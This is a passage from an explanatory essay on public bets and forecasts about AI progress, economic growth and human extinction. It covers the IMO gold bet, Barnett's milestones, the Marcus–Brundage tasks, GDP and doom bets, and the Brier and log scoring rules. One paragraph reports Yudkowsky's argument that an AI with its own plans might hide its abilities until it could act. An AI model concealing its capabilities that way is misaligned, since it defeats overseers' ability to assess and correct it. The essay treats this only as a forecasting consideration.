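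They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, gives the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. These are the same probabilities as Ana's and Ben's for the blackout, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did in the four years.

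Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he believed it. At 40%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.3 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.6 bits without one. He stayed at 16%, which limited both his possible gain and his possible loss.

Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind, which few people who bet do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%, but a silver medal would change neither. A gold medal would therefore multiply his odds of transformative AI by 2 (from 1:3 to 2:3) and his odds of a sudden takeoff by about 2.3 (from 3:7 to 1:1).

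He was just as clear that the result would not settle whether his theory was right, because the theory was about valuable fields in which many people compete, and few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. The field had no trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods for it. They had found a question they could settle, but it was far from the one they had been arguing about. This is an example of proxy drift, in which each step towards something measurable can take the bettors further from their original dispute.

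### What counted as a gold

Just before the July 2025 contest, Christiano published detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on Manifold, where people trade on predictions with play money. The AI had to submit one final proof for each problem it attempted, had four and a half hours for each day's three problems, and would get no partial credit. Its makers had to have the software, computers and settings ready beforehand, and they couldn't run a hundred systems and report only the one that won. If a company marked its own answers, Christiano expected to accept the marks as long as they looked defensible.

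The terms of the bet stayed ambiguous for more than three years. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability "existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's bet was about an AI that existed before the International Mathematical Olympiad. Traders in a prediction market on the question, which stood at 45%, argued about whether a new model that did well on the 2024 problems would count. Christiano said that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He would have put the chance at 10% instead of 8% if companies had been free to attempt its problems until December.

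Language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold. The contest's graders confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. The Manifold market resolved to "yes" on 9 December 2025, with Christiano's confirmation, and Yudkowsky won his bit. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Under a rule he had fixed in advance, that was the sixth problem in 2025, and neither model solved it.

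Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI's medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was poor evidence of progress because the problems happened to be either too easy or too hard to show much. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, with easy ones at around 5 and "brutal" ones at 50. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had already reported in May that it had solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The contest therefore showed only that AI's ability was somewhere between medium and brutal, which people already knew. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each model had one chance to submit and produced five proofs without a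 logical gap.

Epoch AI had warned beforehand that a gold medal might reveal little, in a passage that a commenter quotes in *openai claims imo gold medal*. But Epoch was comparing July 2025 with the previous spring, whereas Christiano made his forecast in early 2022, when an AI that could solve medium Olympiad problems would have been big news. The bit of evidence therefore still counts. Luck matters more to the size of the gap between the two forecasters, because the same models might well have missed gold in a year with two hard problems.

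The result is even weaker evidence on whether progress is sudden. A Google system had reached silver-medal standard the year before, and two rival companies then got identical scores in the same week, which is roughly what one would expect from gradual progress in a crowded field. On the other hand, Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's effort began only a few months before the contest, with a team of three. When the market closed, one reader of the original bet wrote that they had lost track of which worldviews had led to the disagreement.

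People also disagreed about how much one bit should matter. Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more accurate, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano moved his suggestion to a footnote and agreed that people could reasonably not change their minds much. His arithmetic was right for the two forecasts, but each came from a few hours' thought about a contest. The bet could not show how well either forecast represented its author's general theory.

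### Seven milestones that looked hard

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to found Mechanize, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they named seven milestones, including the Olympiad gold, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would occur. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

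| Milestone | What would settle it | Barnett's view months later |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | A public document giving the scores | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion to rent | An estimate by an agreed method, at the cheapest of three cloud companies' prices | They would lose easily if spending on computing power kept to its trend |
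| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | A public document | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| More than 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Programs that pass every test case | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
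| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Evidence of an error rate below 1%; in a dispute, the robot's makers would give their view | Probably still a sound prediction |
| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Figures from Tesla | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

The terms set strict rules for evidence. For example, a video of the robot counted only if viewers could work out how often it failed. But Barnett and Besiroglu had not looked closely at the tests they chose. Barnett downloaded MATH only after a Google model scored over 50% on it, and he found that many of its supposedly competition-level problems needed only routine steps. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old.

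A list of seven milestones can also make a bet riskier than it looks. Suppose each milestone had a 20% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance that none occurs is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and the chance that exactly one occurs is 37%, so the chance that two or more occur is 42%. Someone who thinks each milestone is unlikely could therefore still have a nearly even chance of losing a bet that at most one will occur.

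Only two people reached a final agreement with them. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett said he had a more than 50% chance of losing to Helm-Burger, but he would win $1,500 or lose $500, so he came out ahead on average as long as his chance of winning was above 25%. Helm-Burger needed a chance above 75%. From the odds, an onlooker can infer only that Helm-Burger put his own chance of winning above 75% and Barnett put it below.

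This was also the main complaint from other readers. One objected that a person who gives short timelines a 30% chance can consistently refuse a bet that makes sense only at 75%, or at 50% for the earlier deadline. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than AGI itself. Other readers answered that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes. The person who wrote the original warning expected only the MMLU and APPS milestones to be met in the future they had in mind, and retracted the post. Both sides had assumed that their disagreement about AGI would extend to self-driving cars and robots, but much of it did not.

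The payoff was another difficulty. Even someone certain of beating Barnett and Besiroglu by 2030 would have earned $500 on a stake of $1,500 over nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year. One reader pointed out that an index fund would probably do better. Another doubted that either party would still care about $1,000 once AGI existed. Readers also mentioned a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan had paid Yudkowsky in advance. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

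Commenters disagreed about how small the stakes were. One called $1,000 basically nothing, and another answered that it would at times have been nearly life-saving for people they knew. A sum large enough to show a rich person's sincerity may be more than a poor person can risk, so who accepts a bet depends partly on who can afford to lose it. Helm-Burger said that the money would hardly affect his next three years and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously.

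Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He had not yet lost, but thought he could now win only on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid. Barnett explained on another Manifold page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. AI later passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the robot and car milestones.

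Losing the bet did not persuade Barnett that transformative AI was only a few years away. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he moved his median date for it from about 2070 to 2047. He defined that date as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, or an event of similar importance occurs. He credited the change to his experience of language models such as ChatGPT, a forecasting model of his own that gave 2037, and second thoughts about how long regulation would delay AI. When a commenter told him that losing the bet ought to bring his estimate down to between 2025 and 2029, he replied that it depended on the meaning of AGI. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but 2047 still seemed right to him for AI that transforms the human condition.

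That distinction is legitimate, and he had drawn it when he offered the bet, saying there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. But because of that gap, the bet tested a claim about benchmarks, on which he was badly wrong, and could not test his claim about the economy, which was why he expected AGI to take so long.

### Who decides what is "Pulitzer-caliber"?

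On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet that depends on ten tasks rather than a single benchmark. The tasks, listed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, come from Marcus's earlier proposals for testing AGI and exclude any that need a robot. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

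Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges by mutual agreement, and the announcement names none. The judges have to decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. This protects Brundage from losing because no company saw a profit in, say, AI-written obituaries, but it may require the judges to guess what an untried system would do. The terms allow some tailoring of a system to a task, but not a separate system for each, so that Brundage can't win with ten unrelated programs.

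The second column of the table below is an estimate for December 2026, with just over a year to go. The judges may disagree with it.

| Task | Can AI do it in December 2026? | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and discuss it without inventing anything | Probably | Whether one invented detail is a failure |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Almost certainly | Who writes the questions, and how many errors are too many |
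| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Probably, if it checks its sources | Whether they match those in the *New York Times*, the standard in a later amendment |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Unclear | How many failures "almost any" allows |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably, since software can look up every case | Whether a brief is persuasive |
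| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert | It can write that much, but seldom without bugs | Whether "bug-free" means that testers found no bugs or that none exist |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Disputable | What "Pulitzer-caliber" means |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Disputable | What "Oscar-caliber" means |
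| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably, in mathematics | Whether the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, counts although mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and how much people contributed to it |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably, since AI can correct its work whenever the computer rejects it | Which 20 papers to use, since AI must succeed on all of them |

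On this estimate, AI can probably do five of the ten tasks already. If the judges decide that AI has failed the book and screenplay tasks, Brundage wins only if it does all the other eight, including the video games, the bug-free code and the scientific discovery. The result may depend on how the judges interpret the word "caliber".

There is no objective test of whether a book is Pulitzer-caliber. The prize committee honours very few books each year, so some that are good enough do not win, and it can't certify a book that nobody entered. Critics could judge books without knowing who wrote them, but they would recognise any past winner. To settle a bet on whether an AI can write such a book, the judges would need something like unpublished manuscripts by former finalists to mix with the AI's, and a rule for how highly critics must rank the AI's work. A bet about non-fiction is harder still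 to settle, because much of the best non-fiction depends on years of interviews, and it is unclear whether an AI that asked a person to conduct them would have worked with "little or no human involvement".

Marcus and Brundage had a reason to give the judges so much freedom, since strict rules written in 2024 could have produced absurd results in 2027, as the MATH milestone might have for Barnett. They have also tightened the wording in response to critics. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on theorems in existing formal libraries, or on a small amount of extra reading. But the number of extra pages is still listed as "TBA". They could reduce the risk of a quarrel by naming the judges now and having them mark a few sample books.

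Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failure would be weak evidence against it. Few people could write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, so an AI could do every ordinary office job and still fall short of eight. The single threshold also discards information, because Brundage loses the bet whether AI can do seven of the tasks or none.

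At ten-to-one odds, Brundage stands to lose ten times what he could win, so the bet is fair to him only if he gives AI at least a 91% chance of success. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of being right, so readers cannot tell from the odds whether he is nearly certain he will win or thinks he will probably lose. According to an update to the announcement, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

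Even Brundage's 91% is less firm than it looks. Both men promised to give away their full amounts whoever wins, so Brundage will be $20,000 poorer regardless and is betting only on who picks the charity. That suits a public gesture but removes most of the financial penalty for overconfidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 54 forecasters who had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* by January 2025 gave Marcus an 83% chance. If Marcus wins, they will outscore Brundage by at least 3.2 bits, and if he loses, Brundage will outscore them by at least 2.4 bits. Marcus can't be scored this way because he has not stated a probability.

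### Fifteen per cent in a year

In August 2026 five people bet on AI's effect on the economy, which Barnett thought his benchmarks had missed. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they had a deal by 16 August. Under the terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per head (inflation-adjusted output per person) has grown by at least 15% within a year. It normally grows by around 2% a year.

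MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen staked $60,000 in all against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, at odds of 4:1. They made three separate bets, so nobody is responsible for a partner's debts. MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. No quarter so far has come close to the threshold.

| Clause | The problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Bettors use one named series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a US government agency | A loser could otherwise prefer another measure of growth |
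| Output per head must be 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier | A rebound from a deep recession would look like explosive growth |
| Only human beings count as population | If officials counted ten AI systems for every person, output per head would fall to an eleventh |
| The bet ends as soon as a BEA release shows enough growth | Winners in 2030 would have to wait until 2034 for their money |
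| For growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the BEA's third estimate decides, and later revisions do not reopen the bet | Early estimates change, and the debt could change hands repeatedly |
| Stakes rise with consumer prices | Inflation could make the winnings trivial |
| If the result is unclear or the BEA drops the series, a neutral arbiter decides | The bet would have no answer |
| Nobody deposits any money | $300,000 would sit idle for more than seven years |

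The bettors needed the clause about earlier peaks because a recovery from a recession can produce rapid growth. If output per head fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6% over the year but be no higher than before the recession. MacAskill's side would win if only growth over the year counted, but lose under the clause about earlier peaks. If output per head rose from 100 to 116 in a year without a recession, his side would win either way.

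Moll posted the clause about recessions, and MacAskill posted the one about counting only humans. Each clause covered a way its author's side might lose unfairly, which is a good reason to let opponents write the terms together. The two reached agreement within days, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky had failed to find terms for a bet on world growth. MacAskill and Moll made agreement easier by choosing a deadline seven years away and an event that would probably leave everyone alive and able to pay.

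The terms still have two weaknesses. The bettors will choose the arbiter later, when they may already know which side a given person would favour. There is also no deposit, so the winners must trust the losers to pay, though all five made their promises in public under their own names and would damage their reputations by breaking them.

### Why the odds are not 20%

Odds of 4:1 imply a 20% probability of explosive growth. If a dollar is equally useful whatever happens, MacAskill should accept the bet if he thinks the chance is above 20%, and Moll should accept if he thinks it is below. But if the economy explodes, the bettors may be much richer and have little use for their winnings.

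Let *p* be the probability of explosive growth and *v* the value of a dollar if it happens, relative to its value otherwise. At 4:1 odds, someone on MacAskill's side expects to gain 4*pv* and lose 1 − *p* for each dollar staked, and so breaks even when *p* = 1/(1 + 4*v*). If a dollar keeps its full value (*v* = 1), the break-even probability is 20%. It rises to 33% if a dollar is worth half as much, and to 50% if it is worth a quarter as much. Explosive growth might also make money more valuable, for example to someone who lost their job to AI and had no share in the new wealth. If a dollar were worth twice as much, the break-even probability would be 11%.

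People can bet against each other even when they agree on the probability. Suppose two bettors both put the chance of explosive growth at 30%. One bets that it will happen and will give any winnings to charity, where a dollar would do as much good after explosive growth as before. This bettor would profit on average at any probability above 20%. The other bets that it won't happen and thinks a dollar would be worth half as much after explosive growth, and so would profit on average at any probability below 33%. At 30%, both expect to gain. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival, though it is hard to say whether such a charity would need the money more or less by then.

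Wealth and caution also distort the odds. Ho risks $200,000 to win $50,000. Economists often model a cautious person as someone for whom each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Such a person with $400,000 in total would accept Ho's terms only if they put the chance of explosive growth below about 14.5%, while a billionaire would accept at almost any probability below 20%. If the cautious person refused, an onlooker might wrongly conclude that they expected explosive growth. Smaller stakes would solve this problem because they barely change anyone's wealth, but they also give bettors less reason to think hard about the terms. Asking each person to state a probability as well as a stake would help more. The document gives only the probability that the odds imply.

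The bet is an imperfect test of the dispute about AI's effect on the economy, partly because of its threshold. If output per head grew by 10% a year from 2029, economists would be astonished, but Moll and Ho would still collect $60,000. If it grew by 15% because of an invention unrelated to AI, MacAskill's side would win, since the terms do not mention the cause. Leaving out the cause is sensible, because the bettors would probably argue about it for years, and nothing other than AI seems likely to produce such growth by 2033.

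GDP is a worse guide to how dangerous AI has become. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky argued in his debate with Christiano that regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and that an AI with plans of its own might hide its abilities until it could act on them. Growth would then look ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe. Someone who expected this could agree with Moll about growth in every quarter up to 2033 and still think that AI was about to kill everyone.

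## Can anyone bet on human extinction?

A pessimist can't gain from an ordinary bet on human extinction. They lose money if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to pay or spend the winnings.

The economist Garett Jones described a way round this for Econlib (2012). The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum only if the world still exists on an agreed date. Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" because it pays out only if disaster doesn't happen. He thought a fair repayment for $1 today might be $2 in twelve years if the pessimist pledged property as security, and perhaps $4 if not.

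### A hundred dollars until 2030

Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers the fear of AI fanciful, made a bet on human extinction with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that nobody controls and whose goals conflict with ours) ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

The wording of the bet leaves little room to dispute the result. If any biological human is still alive on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended. Neither man may argue that we live in a simulation, or that an AI has fooled us into thinking we survived. If the official price index becomes unreliable, they will agree on another. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI to destroy the world, though he could not collect in that case.

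So the event and the date are clear, but the odds are much harder to interpret. Let *p* be the chance that Yudkowsky gives to the world's ending in time, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that he could earn on his savings. To have $200 in 13 years, he must set aside 200/(1 + *r*)^13 dollars today. He will owe the money only if the world survives, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so the debt costs him (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)^13 on average. He breaks even when that equals the $100 he received, which gives

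*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

If savings earn nothing, the break-even probability is 50%. It drops to about 35% if they earn 2% a year and to about 6% if they earn 5%. At 5.5% it reaches zero, because $100 would double by 2030. Someone who doesn't know which return Yudkowsky had in mind can infer only that he put the risk above some figure between 6% and 50%, and even that assumes he was trying to make money.

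Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of what he believed about extinction. Suppose he would otherwise have left the $100 invested until 2030. If the world ends, he loses the money either way. If it survives, he does better with the bet as long as real returns stay below 5.5%. So if he expected returns below that, he should have taken the bet even if he thought we were probably doomed. Caplan more or less acknowledged this, calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. That was a safe position, since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates had never gone above 5% in their data.

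A pessimist who can get a bank loan is in the same position, because a bank can't collect after extinction either. At 4% above inflation, the debt on a $100 loan grows to about $167 in 13 years. That is less than $200, so the loan is the better deal no matter how likely extinction is. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

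Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world in the joking hope that Caplan's winning streak would continue, not to make money. He explained in the same comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

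Another reader, entirelyuseless, reported a smaller bet that comes closer to what Yudkowsky now argues in his book. This reader paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he gives that combination less than a 1% chance. But he could think it that unlikely either because such an AI would kill us or because nobody will build one while both of them are around to settle the bet. They would also have to agree on whether a given machine was superintelligent.

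### Ten thousand euros until 2028

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side in bets on human extinction at least three times. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) gives the terms of the largest of these. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn will transfer €20,000, increased in line with US consumer prices, to Grilo or an organisation that Grilo chooses. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

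Grilo wanted more money for animal charities, and he calculated how much he had to trust Colbourn. Shares earning 5% a year after inflation would have turned his €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. He therefore gains more from the bet than from shares if he expects to receive at least 60% of the €20,000.

*Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) describes the second arrangement, in which a donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. This condition covers a catastrophe that leaves many survivors, and the earlier instalment lets the donor find out sooner whether Colbourn pays.

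Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes the third bet. He paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan writes that Yudkowsky accepted the same terms, and the ratio does match. But Yudkowsky had 13 years to double the money and Colbourn has less than four, so Colbourn is promising Caplan a return of at least 19% a year.

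The table gives the probability that extinction must exceed for a pessimist to gain from each of the three two-for-one bets. The formula is the same, with the number of years changed.

| Real return on savings | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn with Grilo, 3.67 years | Colbourn with Caplan, just under 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
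| 10% | The bet pays even if extinction is impossible | 29% | 27% |

Interest matters less over a short period, so Colbourn's bets are better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's. In a comment on Grilo's post, Colbourn said he thought there was a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. He also expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived. But he had motives besides money, which weakens the evidence. He thought PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than in 2028, and he wanted the publicity.

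Any of these reasons could justify the bet to someone less worried than he was. Investment returns make it hardest to infer a probability from the odds, because AI might bring an economic boom. Chow and colleagues calculate that if people knew growth was about to jump from 2% to 30% a year, real interest rates would rise from 3% to 31%. At 31%, Caplan's $250 would grow to roughly $700 by 2030, enough to repay him and leave about $200. So someone who was sure of a boom and had no fear of extinction should also have accepted his terms.

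### Why a sincere pessimist is a poor borrower

Suppose a woman who is sure that the world will end in 2029 has €20,000 in savings. An optimist offers her €10,000 now but insists that she lock up her €20,000 as security. The bet cuts what she can spend before the end from €20,000 to €10,000. Commenters on Grilo's post raised this objection with Colbourn, and one credited it to Yudkowsky. Colbourn replied that he was keeping about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought we had an even chance of surviving the next five years.

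A bettor who expects extinction has better options than a cash deposit. Gwern pointed out in the comments on Jones's post that someone who mortgages a house has both the loan and a place to live until the end. A reader of *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's idea, added that she could work off the debt afterwards. She would then benefit from the bet, because it would give her money she would otherwise not have until after the date she expects to die.

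But the optimist has to believe that the pessimist will repay the loan. If she spends everything because she expects the end, she will have nothing left to repay it with if the world survives, and an optimist who foresees this won't lend. As another reader put it, believing in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. Pessimists become worse credit risks as they become more certain, so the people best placed to make these bets are those who, like Colbourn, think survival is about as likely as not.

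Colbourn looked hard for a way to guarantee payment. An outside party could hold the money, but then he couldn't use it. A contract run by software on a cryptocurrency network would need a far larger deposit, in case the currency fell. He was willing to pledge a house, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the agreement. The legal template that bruce published is meant to solve this problem, though bruce doesn't promise that it would stand up in court. Colbourn preferred to stake his reputation. MacAskill and Moll's growth bet also relies on reputation, but neither of them expects to die before the debt falls due.

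The risk of default also makes the odds misleading. If Caplan thought there was a one-in-four chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs would forget or refuse to pay, he could expect $150 rather than $200, and his expected return would fall from 5.5% to 3.2% a year. One of his readers considered this risk the most important factor in the value of the bet, ahead of interest rates and the chance of the world ending.

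### Betting on a smaller disaster

Bettors can avoid prepayment by choosing an event they would survive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of their bet. Caplan owes $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky owes $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

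World output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At the usual pace, it would grow to only about 1.7 times its starting size. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. Leaving aside interest and the changing value of money, he expects to gain if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six.

Caplan is the judge of his own bet. He decides whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either line, and he has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as whatever AI systems might build in outer space for their own purposes. The word "plausible" favours Karnofsky, because Caplan could doubt that output had quadrupled and still have to pay. But if one estimate put output at 3.8 times the 2024 level and another at 4.1, Caplan would make the decision with $5,000 and a betting record he is proud of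 at stake. He has named three people to judge in his place, but only if he or Karnofsky dies or becomes incapacitated, in which case no money changes hands.

Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war unrelated to AI halved the world economy. And because he wins on either a boom or a collapse, a win wouldn't by itself show whether the people who feared AI had been right.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen instead tells people who fear AI to use the stock market, by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, contracts that pay off when share prices fall far below their present level. He argues that many, perhaps most, of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm before everyone dies, when the owners could profit from their puts. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most probably boost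 the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second.

Cowen has a good case against anyone who expects a slow, visible slide into disaster. But people who expect a boom and then a sudden end, as Chivers does, would pay for the puts every year and never collect. That gives them a reason to refuse even if they are sincere, though Cowen suspects that the worriers refuse because, deep down, they don't think AI will be that bad. A payout would also be ambiguous, because the pessimists could profit from a collapse in share prices that happened only because investors had overpaid for AI companies whose products disappointed them.

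### What the money can show

Caplan draws a similar conclusion from never having met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. That is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain the end will come soon. It is weaker against someone who gives it a 20% chance, because that person has an 80% chance of living with the debts.

A reader of the 2017 post mocked the idea that people could prove their sincerity on the most important matters by betting sums that are trivial next to thirteen years' income. Colbourn agreed that the amount had to be significant and offered to go up to $250,000. Others worried that when people accept poor financial deals for the publicity, bets in general become a less useful guide to what people believe. The statistics blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* notes more broadly that people bet to make a point or for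 laughs, and that the public hears about only some bets. It mentions that Caplan has won 23 bets out of 23. One of Caplan's readers attributed his success to skill at finding people who will make bad bets.

Yudkowsky and Colbourn have each publicly committed to a date after which anyone can see that he lost, and Colbourn has put up enough money for the loss to hurt. An onlooker can't infer a probability from the money or the odds, and has to ask for it separately. Colbourn and Grilo did state theirs. Colbourn gave about a 50% chance that nobody would be left to repay Grilo by the end of 2027, and Grilo's estimate works out at less than one in a million for the same period. If people are still here on 1 January 2028, Grilo will have gained one bit on Colbourn, as he would have even if he had sent no money. If they are not, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, but Colbourn will be about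 twenty bits ahead.

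## What do scoring rules reward, and can they reach claims about 2100?

Readers can compare Colbourn's view with Grilo's because each stated a probability of extinction, regardless of the money that changed hands. Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities directly. They put the same questions to many people, wait for the outcomes and grade the answers with a formula called a scoring rule. Forecasters don't have to find an opponent, negotiate odds or trust a stranger to pay. But organisers can't score an answer until the outcome is known, and for questions about 2100 that is 74 years away.

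### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) does this, so on its scale the worst score is 2 and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

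Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The event happens with probability *q*, for a score of (1 − *p*)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *q*, for a score of *p*². The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Someone who believes 30% but says 50%, perhaps to sound more alarmed, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to their expected score.

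Simpler formulas can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the organisers used the distance between probability and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believed *q* and reported *p* would have an expected penalty of *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, which rises with *p* whenever *q* is below a half. Forecasters who believed 5%, 30% or 49% would therefore all do best by saying 0%.

The logarithmic score, or log penalty, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of one bit whatever happens. A 25% forecast receives two bits if the event happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. This rule is also proper, and the earlier comparison of Ana and Ben relies on it, because the bits one forecaster gains on another are the difference between their log penalties.

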